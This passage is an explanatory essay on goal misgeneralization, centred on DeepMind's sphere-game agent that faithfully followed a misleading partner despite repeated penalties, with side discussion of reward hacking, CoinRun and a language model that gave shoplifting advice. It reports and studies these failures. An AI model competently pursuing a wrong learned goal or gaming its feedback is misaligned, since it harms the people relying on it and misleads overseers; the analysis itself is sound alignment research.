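They evaluated each pairing with 100 random seeds, which are numbers that fix the program's random choices, such as where the spheres and obstacles go. For each pairing they calculated the average score and a 95 per cent bootstrap interval, which indicates how much the average might change with different seeds. The usual way to compute one is to draw 100 scores at random from the 100 measured ones, allowing repeats, and average them. After many such draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

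Shah and colleagues note on their paper's web page that the agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it. The agent kept following when its partner was the anti-expert, and scored far below a random policy.

Shah and colleagues show the average scores in a bar chart and don't give the values in their text, but the scoring rules allow a rough estimate of how low they could have been. In the flat five-sphere game discussed earlier, in a world of the same size, the expert bot seems to have entered about 23 spheres per run. The program chooses the correct order at random, so wrong moves should be about as long as right ones on average, and an agent that follows an anti-expert should enter about as many spheres. Only the first would earn a point and the other 22 would each lose one, for a total of about −21. The real average was probably less extreme, because obstacles slow players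 down and the agent may not have followed perfectly.

The random policy is easy to confuse with the random bot. A random policy would control the agent's own avatar and usually earn 0 or 1. When the trained agent is paired with a random bot, it still controls its own avatar, and only its partner acts randomly. The paper's text doesn't discuss how the agent did in that pairing.

The researchers randomly selected all the sphere game videos on their web page, both with the expert and with the anti-expert, so the clips of the agent following the anti-expert were not chosen to show its worst moments. For the other games on the page, they put cherry-picked videos first, label them as such, and link to randomly selected ones.

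Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the anti-expert to a yellow sphere and then to a purple one, receive a penalty, and then stop following and explore until it found the correct order. That is a demanding standard, because the agent can't tell from a single penalty whether its partner is wrong about the order or merely stumbled into the wrong sphere. The tests with noisy experts show that staying with a clumsy partner can help. But the agent in the anti-expert test received far more than one penalty, and with no dropout it lost points at nearly every sphere for the whole episode.

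### Could something other than the partner explain the result?

The test worlds may have been unfamiliar in other ways. When the cultural transmission team analysed their agent, they used a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network saved at some point during training. The ranges set by ADR grew and shrank throughout the run, so the choice of checkpoint determined what the agent had recently practised. The team looked for a moment when three conditions held:

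- the ranges of the training settings had reached, on average, at least 55 per cent of their permitted maximum;
- no single range was below 10 per cent of its maximum;
- the cultural transmission metric averaged at least 0.80.

The training worlds were between 20 and 26 metres on a side at the checkpoint they selected. They also tested the agent in unfamiliar world sizes up to 31 metres, and its performance fell gradually as the worlds grew. Shah and colleagues don't specify which checkpoint they used for their 32-metre worlds. If it was the same one, the agent faced both a new kind of partner and a world almost a quarter wider than any in its training range. It was also slightly unusual for the partner never to disappear, since in training it had come and gone within episodes.

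Neither of these changes can explain the low score, because both also applied when the partner was an expert, and the agent did well then. It could evidently cope with the size of the worlds, the obstacles and the partner's constant presence. The important difference between the two pairings was which spheres the partner visited.

The test can't show how much the result depends on this particular agent. The agent had finished training, so the 100 seeds could vary only the test episodes, and the bootstrap intervals describe how the average changes from one set of worlds to another. A second agent, trained by the same method from different starting weights, might follow an anti-expert for longer or give up sooner. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained ten agents for each variant in their ablations, but did not do the same for the anti-expert test.

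### The same agent with its view upside down

Shah and colleagues contrast the anti-expert with another change the agent had never encountered in training. They flipped its observations vertically, so that things above it appeared below it and vice versa. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues call this capability misgeneralization because the agent's skills broke down.

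A stuck agent gains no points but loses hardly any. To score as badly as the agent did with the anti-expert, a player has to be good at most of the game, because it must keep track of its partner, get past the obstacles and reach one wrong sphere after another. The agent would have scored higher if it had been worse at jumping or had lost sight of the bot more often.

This is the main reason Shah and colleagues treat the two failures separately. They argue that a system that keeps its abilities but applies them to the wrong end can do more harm than one that simply breaks, and the sphere game provides a small, measurable example. The difference in scores doesn't settle whether the agent's behaviour amounts to having a goal.

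The evidence for this contrast is less systematic than the anti-expert test, since Shah and colleagues illustrate the flipped view with a picture of one episode and report no average for it. Flipping the observations also scrambles nearly everything the agent senses, while replacing the partner leaves its senses intact, so it is no surprise that the agent could still navigate with a different partner but not with a flipped view.

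### The 2023 version and the question of replication

Bhoopchand and colleagues published their peer-reviewed version on 28 November 2023, more than a year after the safety paper. The new title described the agent's ability as "few-shot imitation", which means the agent can copy a behaviour after seeing it only a few times.

In a glossary in the supplement to this version, Bhoopchand and colleagues define the fidelity of cultural transmission as the extent to which the agent can reproduce the expert's behaviour without mistakes. In the sphere game, they take this to mean reliably reproducing the same correct patterns of visits as the expert. An agent that faithfully repeats a wrong route doesn't meet this definition, although the team's 2022 analysis of fidelity included such an episode.

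The four episodes and the anti-expert test support each other, but they are not independent replications, because DeepMind researchers carried out both using MEDAL-ADR agents that the cultural transmission team had trained. The later test had different investigators, many more episodes and a partner that was wrong throughout. To replicate the finding independently, another group would have to train a new agent by the published method and give it a misleading partner.

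## Why did correct rewards not teach them to stop following?

Following the partner was never a mistake during training, because every partner always headed for a correct sphere. An agent that always followed would therefore have earned almost exactly as much reward as one that followed only while doing so earned reward. Training compares policies by their rewards, so it doesn't favor either of two policies that earn the same. Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that several policies fit the training data but behave differently in situations the data don't include.

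### Two policies with the same score

Shah and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. A network is a function f with weights θ, which training adjusts to get a high score on the training data. Suppose two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well in training but behave differently in the test. The training score does not favor θ₁, so which setting the network ends up with depends on its inductive biases (its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others) and on accidents such as its random starting weights.

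Their smallest example has only three weights. An assistant learns how a user called Alice chooses flights by finding weights for price, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. One of her past choices was between these flights:

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with other weights (1, −5, 2) |
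|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, at night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights favor the first flight, which Alice took, and they also agree about the other choice in her record. But an assistant with the second set treats her as someone who likes expensive night flights. If it had to choose between two non-stop flights, a cheap one by day and an expensive one by night, it would wrongly book the expensive one. Alice's record is accurate, but she never had to choose between two non-stop flights.

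In the sphere game, θ₁ would be "follow the partner while doing so earns reward, otherwise search" and θ₂ would be "follow the partner". Under either policy, the agent carries on from memory while the partner is out of sight. Following an expert always earns reward, so the two policies lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions with an anti-expert, because only θ₁ tells the agent to stop following and search. In the earlier example of twenty spheres, a player that used its penalties finished on +14 and one that never stopped following finished on −18.

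Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one of their examples, a simulated mouse earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that heads for the cheese, except in the few mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

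Let α be the share of training tasks in which the two goals require different behavior, and scale the scores to run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those tasks and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it may end up with the one that pursues the wrong goal.

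In the sphere game α was zero, because the team included no misleading partners. The condition α ≤ ε then holds even when ε is zero, so a perfect training algorithm with unlimited time could still have produced an agent that follows anybody. The theorem covers only what training may produce. Predicting the actual outcome would also require knowing the inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out.

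Their experiments suggest that a few exceptions in training may not be enough. In two of their three maze games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals differed in about 10 per cent of the mazes. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid game with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were around nearly all the time. In tests of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, so it missed apples. In training, it had earned points for apples and never for shields, which gave it the information it needed, but it had lost very little by ignoring that information.

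### Seeing a penalty and using it

The sphere agent received its previous reward as an input, so every penalty reached the network. A network can learn to give a single number a lot of weight, so the agent could learn to use the penalty even though it arrived alongside 1,764 numbers from the simulated laser scanner on each step (14 × 14 rays with nine values each). In the simple four-sphere run, the agent eventually learned to work out the order from the results of its own attempts.

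During training the partner was always right, so every penalty came from the agent's own mistakes. It might have brushed against a sphere on the way to another, lost sight of the partner or misremembered the route. In each case it made sense to go back to following the partner. If training taught the agent anything about penalties in the presence of a partner, it was probably to keep following. The agent also got less practice with penalties as it improved. Shah and colleagues note that the finished agent typically visits the spheres correctly on its first try when it has an expert to imitate.

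The scoring rules make a penalty even less useful as a warning about the partner. Suppose the correct order is A-B-C-D-E, and an agent following an expert from B to C enters E by mistake. It loses a point, and E now counts as its first sphere. C is not next to E, so the agent loses another point when it rejoins the expert at C, and it doesn't score again until D. The same happens if it enters A by mistake. If it enters D, it gains a point at C, because C and D are neighbours, but loses one when it turns back to D with the expert. On the strict reading of the rules, which fits the published scores, a follower that slips once therefore gets two penalties, often in a row. In training, an agent that left its partner after two penalties would have been wrong to do so every time.

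The team's study of the network's memory fits this account. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a "goal neuron", one of the 512 numbers in the agent's memory, whose value jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. When the agent was alone, the jump was smaller if the sphere brought a penalty. When the expert was there, penalties no longer had this effect. The researchers suspect that the neuron reflects an expectation of reward. If so, when the agent followed its partner, its expectation of reward was no lower for spheres that brought penalties than for those that didn't. But evidence from one neuron in a few episodes can't show that the network as a whole gives penalties less weight when the expert is present.

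### What an ideal reasoner would conclude

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence against a bad partner can be. Suppose an agent believes that 1 per cent of partners mislead. It gets a penalty at 10 per cent of the spheres it enters with a good partner, because of its own mistakes, and at every sphere it enters with a bad one.

Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise its belief. Each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by

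P(penalty | bad partner) / P(penalty | good partner) = 1 / 0.1 = 10.

The odds start at 1 to 99. The last column of the table gives the agent's expected points from following to one more sphere, given that a good partner is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per sphere and a bad one −1.

| Penalties in a row | Odds that the partner is bad | Chance that the partner is bad | Expected points at the next sphere |
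|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | +0.78 |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% | +0.63 |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | −0.84 |

After one penalty, the agent should keep following its partner. After two, it would do better to stand still. Three penalties are fairly strong evidence that something is wrong with the partner.

The example treats penalties as independent, but in the sphere game one slip often brings two penalties. If the agent is equally likely to slip into any of the three spheres that would cost it a point, a second penalty follows immediately in two cases out of three. With a good partner, the agent would then see two penalties in a row about 7 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and seeing two in a row would raise the chance that the partner is bad to only about 13 per cent. A sensible agent would therefore wait for a longer run of penalties. It would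 get one from an anti-expert, since a faithful follower in that test collects more than twenty penalties by the rough estimate given earlier.

Penalties can teach an agent that its partner is misleading it even if it starts out thinking this very unlikely, as long as its starting belief isn't zero. If the agent in the simple example believed that only one partner in a million misleads, six penalties in a row would raise its estimate of the chance that its own partner does to about 50 per cent, and a seventh would raise it to 91. If it started at zero, the odds would be 0 to 1, and multiplying them by ten after each penalty would still give zero. The agent would then attribute every penalty to its own mistakes.

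None of the partners in the agents' training were misleading. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* suggests that this kind of training can be thought of as building "(approximately) Bayes-optimal" cultural transmission into the network's weights. If so, the agents are close to optimal for the partners they trained with, and an optimal agent that had never met a misleading partner would have no reason to stop following.

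But the Bayesian example models an ideal reasoner, not the network. Nobody has found a number in the network that represents its trust in its partner, and there may not be one. A reasoner who is certain that all partners are good has to keep following, but a neural network that receives twenty penalties in a row has hardly ever been in that situation, and its weights could produce almost any response. It might have stopped or wandered about. The example shows that following was a reasonable policy given the training, and that the penalties were strong evidence for any reasoner willing to consider that a partner might be bad. It doesn't explain why the network generalized from its training by continuing to follow.

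### What may have tilted the agent towards plain following?

Shah and colleagues accept that their account doesn't predict which policy training will produce. It only shows that both are possible. Several features of the sphere agent's training could have favoured plain following, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One possible explanation is that unconditional following is simpler. An agent that follows conditionally needs everything an unconditional follower needs, plus a memory of recent penalties, a way to tell when there have been too many, and another behavior to switch to. These additions brought no extra reward in training, so training did not favor developing them. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture, because no experiment with these agents measured how readily the network learns either policy.

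The agent may also have kept following because it learned to follow first. In the simple run without ADR, it learned to follow in the second of the four phases and to experiment only in the last. By the time it could experiment, it already had a habit that worked, and experimenting had to bring more reward than following to replace it. The training curves show this order, but not whether it affected how the agent later treated a bad partner. Testing this would require training an agent that learned to experiment first and to follow afterwards.

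The attention loss applied whether or not the partner was useful. Agents trained without it never learned to follow, so the loss helped cause following in this set-up. We can't tell from this comparison whether it also made following unconditional, because agents that never follow can't be tested on whether they would stop following a misleading partner. The classifier that the researchers trained on the agent's memory tested only whether the expert was present, not whether the expert was right.

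Searching alone is very hard to learn from nothing under this algorithm, and the agents that trained alone never managed it. But an agent that already knows how to search loses fairly little by doing so. In a five-sphere game, a player that reasons perfectly from its rewards can work out the order with about 1.8 wrong entries on average, counting through the twelve possible cycles. Each wrong entry scores two points less than a correct one, so the player gives up less than four points in a game where an expert earns about 23. In worlds with obstacles, it also loses time walking to the wrong spheres.

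So even a perfect searcher that moved no faster than the expert would have done slightly worse in training than a follower. That small difference may have been enough to keep the agent following, but the ablations don't test this. They compare agents that had a partner with agents that had none, and neither kind could choose between following well and searching well.

Of the possible explanations, the curriculum has the best experimental support, at least as a partial explanation. The agent learned to search in the simple run without ADR but not in the run where ADR kept enlarging the world.

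These results connect the curriculum to the absence of solo search. The idea that this absence leads agents to follow an anti-expert is conjecture. The team reported no test in which an agent from the fourth phase met an anti-expert. Such an agent might have ignored the anti-expert and worked out the order itself, or followed it as the others did.

The measure that guided the curriculum was also unsuited to partners that mislead. Bhoopchand and colleagues define cultural transmission as the extent to which an agent can improve its score during and after the expert's presence, so they assume that the expert is helpful. Their formula divides by the expert's own score. Take an anti-expert that scores −18 and an agent that copies it perfectly, also finishes on −18 whether or not the anti-expert leaves halfway, and scores 0 alone. The formula gives

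½ × (−18 − 0)/(−18) + ½ × (−18 − 0)/(−18) = 1,

which is the value for an ideal learner with a perfect expert. This did no harm in the actual training, where every expert scored well. But a curriculum that used this formula with misleading partners would have counted harmful copying as success.

### Was the reward really correct?

Many AI systems that do something unwanted have a flawed reward. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The systems did well according to the feedback, but the feedback was flawed.

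*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the system optimizes, from the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Reward hacking happens when a system performs well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward. The sphere agent's behavior doesn't fit this definition, because with an anti-expert it did terribly on the reward it had trained on. A researcher watching only that reward would have noticed the problem at once.

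Shah and colleagues make the same distinction with three objectives taken from earlier work at DeepMind. The ideal objective is what the designers wish for, the design objective is what they build into the training, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. The design objective differs from the ideal one in specification gaming and from the revealed one in goal misgeneralization. For the sphere agent, the ideal and design objectives were both to visit the spheres in the correct order, and the revealed objective in the anti-expert test was to follow the partner.

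One can object that this understates the designers' responsibility. Training maximizes the average reward over a particular set of tasks, and the designers choose the tasks as well as the reward. DeepMind's team filled its tasks with experts that were always right and adjusted the tasks so that following would keep earning reward. Following unconditionally is an excellent strategy for those tasks. On this view, the choice of tasks was part of the specification, so the specification was faulty even though the rewards were correct.

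The objection is right that the problem came from the designers' choice of training partners, not from a bug or an accident. A different choice could have given the agent an incentive not to follow bad partners. The objection is also right that the agent never received the feedback that "correct" describes. The reward was correct in the sense that the agent would have lost points if it had followed a wrong partner in training.

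In the sphere game the rewards are certainly correct, because the program applies the same rules to every sphere, whoever led the agent there. Whether rewards are correct is much less clear when people provide the feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. The people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated this answer highly. Shah and colleagues couldn't decide whether the case was goal misgeneralization or specification gaming. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare situations where the right and wrong goals diverge, but they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in those situations.

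Even if the choice of tasks counts as part of the specification, it helps to distinguish a faulty reward from a faulty choice of tasks, because they need different fixes. When the reward is wrong, more training on it tends to make matters worse, and the designers have to change the reward. In the sphere game, raising the penalty for a wrong sphere from −1 to −10 would not have solved the problem. It would have given the agents more reason to avoid slips, and lone agents even more reason to stay away from the spheres. But with the same partners, no episode would have linked that penalty to a partner that was wrong.

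## Did they learn the wrong goal, or lack the skill to search alone?

An agent that never had a reason to leave its partner may have learned the wrong goal. Or it may be unable to find the order of the spheres by itself, and follow because it has no alternative. Both explanations fit the low scores with the anti-expert, but they call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that plans using two internal models, one to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions usually make the agent more competent, but if its judgement is biased, they only help it plan towards the wrong outcome. In the sphere game, an agent with the wrong goal would lose points faster if it learned to walk faster, whereas an agent that lacks a skill needs more training in it.

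### Two definitions of the failure

Shah and colleagues define their terms by what a model does and what a little extra tuning would get it to do:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to perform the task well there.
- A model's behaviour fits a goal in some setting if it already performs the corresponding task well there, without tuning.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits a different goal.

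A goal in this sense is only a description that fits the agent's behaviour. It implies nothing about what happens inside the network, and several goals may fit equally well.

Most of the definition clearly holds in the anti-expert test. The agent's behaviour fits the goal of following the partner rather than the goal of visiting the spheres in the correct order. The definition also requires that someone could quickly tune the agent to visit them in the correct order next to an anti-expert. Nobody demonstrates the order in that test, so the agent would have to work it out from its own rewards, and the dispute is about whether it had that ability.

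Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure for reinforcement learning only, and without this requirement. They ask whether a policy looks goal-directed, and compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes through the test environment. In one, the policy is an agent in a narrow sense, meaning that it pursues some objective R. In the other it is a "device", a fixed rule d that doesn't optimize anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

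p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

where the sums run over all objectives and all rules, and η is the weight that each one gets before anybody has seen the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is on average greater than p_device.

An agent could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization even if no amount of tuning would teach it to search. Someone who thinks the sphere agent lacked the skill to search alone could therefore accept the label under that definition but not under Shah and colleagues'.

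The two definitions are easier to reconcile in CoinRun, a video game that Langosco and colleagues used for their main experiments. The agent runs through a level full of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end, so the agent evidently had most of the skill it needed. The only skill it may have lacked was recognizing the coin in an unfamiliar place, whereas the sphere agent would have needed a skill it never displayed.

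Langosco and colleagues also suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. The sphere game doesn't fit this division neatly because the correct order is part of the reward function and changes with every game, so a player has to learn it while playing. Working out the order would ordinarily count as a skill, but under this suggestion an agent that can't do it has a problem with its goal.

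### Why imitation is both a skill and a goal

In a table of their examples, Shah and colleagues list imitation both as one of the sphere agent's capabilities and as its misgeneralized goal. This follows from their definitions. A model is capable of a task if quick tuning is enough to make it perform the task well, so tasks it already performs well without tuning also count. Every goal that fits the model's behaviour is therefore also one of its capabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, because people might be able to tune the agent quickly to do many things that it doesn't do by itself.

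Langosco and colleagues found another case of a useful skill becoming a wrong goal, in a maze with keys and chests. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it had no use for the extra keys. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests, just as following a partner had been a means of reaching the correct spheres. The comparison is limited, though, because the maze agent clearly knew how to open a chest.

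### The case for a missing skill

The finished sphere agent was poor at playing alone. In the plotted episode without a bot, it failed to solve the task. The cultural transmission metric gives a rough idea of how it did more generally, since the formula can be rearranged as

A_solo/E = (A_full + A_half)/(2E) − CT.

If the agent never outscored the expert, the first term on the right is at most 1. The team analysed a checkpoint at which the metric averaged at least 0.80 in training, so the agent alone scored at most about 20 per cent of what the expert did, on average. The limit is a little looser if the agent sometimes beat the expert. By the earlier estimate, a player that reasons perfectly from its rewards would keep more than 80 per cent of the expert's score in a five-sphere game.

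*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes one episode that the agent failed because it had no partner. The agent entered the same sphere twice and got a reward only the first time. Going straight back into a sphere gives no information about the order, so this was not a promising way to search.

This weakness is unsurprising, because the team deliberately kept its later agents from reaching the training phase in which agents learn to experiment. A sceptic can say that one group of researchers withheld a skill and another group then observed the effects.

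Shah and colleagues give a reason to think the agent could have done better. They write on the paper's web page that because the agent observes its rewards, it would be "straightforward in principle" for it to realize that it is visiting the wrong spheres. But that doesn't show that this network could work out the correct order from a series of penalties, and they report no quick-tuning test of the agent that would answer this question. They therefore have the least evidence here for the condition that distinguishes their definition from the older one.

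Still, failing alone doesn't prove that the agent lacked the capability in their sense. The definition allows for abilities that appear only after some tuning, and one result suggests that a following agent could acquire this one more easily than a fresh network. In the simple run without ADR, an agent that had learned to follow and remember later learned to experiment, which agents trained alone never did. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe cultural transmission as a "bridge" to that ability. But that run used four spheres, where a single mistake can reveal the order, and it doesn't show how quickly the finished agent would have learned to search among five.

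Deciding when to ignore a partner may also be a difficult skill. *The SocialAI school*, a collection of environments for testing social abilities in artificial agents, includes a task in which another character gives cues that are useful only after the agent has completed an introductory exchange with it. Otherwise the cues are random and can mislead. The agent met both kinds of cue in training but could not tell them apart well enough to solve the task. This makes it more plausible that the sphere agent, which had met no misleading partners, lacked the skill too. However, the evidence is indirect. Agents in the same project also failed to acquire the ability to learn by imitation within an episode, while DeepMind's agents acquired it in their own game, so the difference in training methods may matter more than the difficulty of judging when to trust a partner.

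The agent's frozen weights did not guarantee that it would fail, since it can learn a new order from an expert while those weights stay frozen.

### When the agent had no need to search

The missing-skill explanation is strongest when the partner misleads from the start. It is weaker for the episode in which the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through, because by then the agent probably knew the correct route and no longer needed to search for it.

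At the expert bot's pace in the flat five-sphere game, the 900 steps before the switch are enough to visit eleven or twelve spheres, or a little over two laps. The pace in the plotted episodes may have differed, but when the bot disappeared instead of switching, a demonstration of that length was enough for the agent to continue alone.

One possible answer for the sceptic is that the new route overwrote the old one in the agent's memory. The agent does store wrong routes, since it repeated one after a misleading bot had gone. But when the agent reached the first wrong sphere after the switch, the bot had demonstrated only one wrong link. It would be odd if that had already erased the memory of two laps on the correct route.

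The other answer is that training never required the agent to rely on its memory while a partner was in view. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent recognizes when it can draw on another player's knowledge and when it has to act alone. In training, it could tell which situation it was in by whether the expert was visible. The agent may therefore never have learned to ignore a partner it could see.

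This answer is reasonable, but it makes the missing skill much simpler than solving a puzzle by elimination. The agent only has to keep to a route it knows while another avatar goes somewhere else.

In the anti-expert test, an agent that stopped after its first sphere would have finished on +1, far better than this agent did, without remembering a route or knowing how to search. An inability to search explains why the agent gained no points by visiting spheres in the right order, but not why it kept walking into spheres that lost it points. To explain that, a sceptic would also have to claim that the agent lacked the skill to react to penalties while it had a partner.

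An agent that can move, follow, remember and stand still, and lacks only the ability to change course after bad results, is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't pursue good results in the first place. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a related difficulty for agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the distinction between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour. But evaluating a target takes capability, because the agent has to understand whether and how it could get there, so better estimates reduce both kinds of failure. The sphere agent doesn't plan this way, but something similar applies to it. The partner's next sphere is in effect its target, and the penalties are evidence about whether that target is good. Failure to use this evidence can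 count as a weak skill or as a wrong goal.

On balance, the switched episode favours the explanation that the agent learned the wrong goal, in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the agent had just shown under nearly the same conditions that it could do what the intended goal required. But this evidence is only one plotted episode compared with one other. The anti-expert test is much stronger statistically, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations because the agent never saw the correct order in that test.

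### What the researchers found in the agent's memory

DeepMind's team also looked inside the network for numbers with a recognizable role, which they call neurons. Besides the "goal neuron" mentioned earlier, they found "social neurons", which track whether the expert is present.

The social neurons are the few whose values the classifier described earlier relied on to detect the expert. The team trained the classifier on 70 per cent of the records from 200 episodes in which the expert dropped out at varying moments, and tested it on the rest. They counted a neuron as social if its weight in the classifier exceeded 0.05, and these neurons accounted for more than 90 per cent of the total weight. In an example episode, their values changed sharply in size or sign when the expert dropped out.

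The researchers then replaced the social neurons' values in the test records with random ones and, in a separate check, replaced all the other neurons' values instead. The social neurons alone were still enough for the classifier to identify reliably whether the expert was present. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls these changes causal interventions. They are causal interventions on the classifier's inputs, but they altered recorded data rather than the agent's neurons during play, so they can't show whether the agent uses the social neurons to decide where to go.

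The goal neuron is number 123 of the 512. The team noticed it because its value rises and falls in a regular pattern over an episode. The value jumps when the agent enters a sphere, stays high while the agent is inside, dips slightly just before the agent leaves, and then drops to around zero. It also jumps when the agent enters the same sphere a second time and earns no reward.

The team links this neuron to decisiveness and intention as well as to the expectation of reward. If that is right, penalties not weakening the neuron's jump when the expert was present would fit an agent that pursues the correct order and trusts its partner too much. It would equally fit an agent that simply follows its partner, if that agent's expectations don't affect where it goes. A neuron that mostly responds to being inside a sphere would also produce much the same pattern, even if its activity didn't reflect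 any expectation.

None of this directly shows whether the network distinguishes good partners from bad ones. Researchers could test that by training another classifier to tell from the same 512 numbers whether the current partner is an expert or an anti-expert. If the classifier succeeded once the agent had received a few penalties, the agent's memory would contain information about which kind of partner it has, and the agent would be failing to use it well.

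### Other descriptions of the same behaviour

In their account for a general audience, Shah and colleagues write that the agent competently pursues the goal "follow the red agent", red being the partner's colour in their videos. This description is incomplete, because in one plotted episode the agent repeated a wrong route after the bot had gone and there was nobody to follow. "Carry out the route that the partner demonstrates" also covers that episode and is closer to the imitation they list in their table.

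The agent's behavior can also be described more simply, without goals. Suppose it has two fixed rules: when a partner is in view, it goes where the partner goes, and otherwise it repeats the last route. Seeing the partner would then trigger following automatically. These rules fit all four plotted episodes, including the one where the bot never appeared, because the agent then had no route to repeat.

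This makes no difference under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a reflex that reliably produces following fits the goal of following. It could matter a great deal under Langosco and colleagues' definition, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a player enters one sphere and then makes nineteen moves, each to one of four other spheres, and always picks the one its partner picked. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular formula in which the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. If the objective gives one point per matching move, each match has a probability of e/(e + 3), or about 0.48, and the probability of all nineteen matching is a little under one in a million.

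A device that picks spheres at random has a 0.25 probability of making each match, so the whole path is about 200,000 times less likely than under the agent explanation, and the player looks strongly goal-directed by comparison. But a device with the rule "go where the partner goes" produces the path with certainty. Even if that rule starts with a weight of only one in a thousand, the device explanation is favored over the agent explanation by more than a thousand to one. With a larger reward per match, the agent explanation is nearly as good as the rule, and the starting weights then determine which is favored.

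The toy version leaves out everything the player does between spheres, which a goal explains better than a reflex does. The real agent reached its partner's spheres over bumpy ground, around some obstacles and over others, in worlds it had never seen. A reflex describes its choice of sphere well, but a fixed rule that also covered the journey would have to be very long. "Get to where the partner is going" is a much shorter description.

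Alternatively, the agent may have had the intended goal but falsely believed that its partner was infallible. An agent with that belief would follow an anti-expert just as faithfully as an agent whose only goal is to follow. People make this kind of mistake when they trust a bad guide, even though they want to reach their destination. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish this case from a wrong goal, because it refers only to behaviour and the effects of tuning.

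Langosco and colleagues could similarly describe their CoinRun agent's goal in two ways. It might have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, and both would produce the same runs. They argue that finding one plausible wrong objective is enough for their purposes, but they ran further experiments, which supported moving right. They also found that two parts of one trained system, the part that chooses actions and the critic that estimates future reward, had learned different wrong objectives. The sphere agent has the same two parts, so it may not have had a single goal.

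### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test follows from Shah and colleagues' definition. Researchers would briefly train the finished agent with anti-experts and see whether it learns to find the correct order. The main run lasted about 1.2 billion steps, so a brief run could be one per cent of that, or 12 million steps, which is three hours of training or about 6,700 episodes. A fresh network given the same brief training would serve as a comparison.

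If the agent's scores with an anti-expert rose to a good searcher's level within a small part of that time, it would be fair to conclude that the agent had the capability all along. A slow rise would suggest that the tuning taught it something new. The agent might also learn only to avoid the spheres. It would then have been able to react to penalties but not to search, so the missing-skill explanation would be right about searching but wrong about reacting to penalties.

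Putting an expert and an anti-expert in the same world would remove the need to search, because the agent would only have to stay with the partner whose spheres earn points. Langosco and colleagues used a similar forced choice in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. In the sphere game, the test would be whether the agent switches partners after its first choice. An agent that seeks the correct order but can't search alone should move to the expert after a few penalties, while an agent whose goal is to follow has no reason to prefer either partner.

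The result could mislead if the agent can't cope with two partners. It trained with one at a time, and its rays detect avatars but not their colour, so it would have to tell the two apart by their positions. A control with two experts that go around the cycle in opposite directions would help, because both directions are correct. An agent that does badly with them is confused by the number of partners.

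The switched episode is the easiest to repeat because it needs no further training. Researchers could run it in hundreds of worlds, with the switch at different times, and count how many wrong spheres the agent enters before it leaves the bot, if it ever does. They could also hide the bot after one, five or ten wrong spheres. If the agent then went back to the correct route, its memory must have held that route while it followed the bot, so overwriting could not explain the penalties. If it went back after one wrong sphere but not after ten, overwriting would explain the later penalties but not the first ones.

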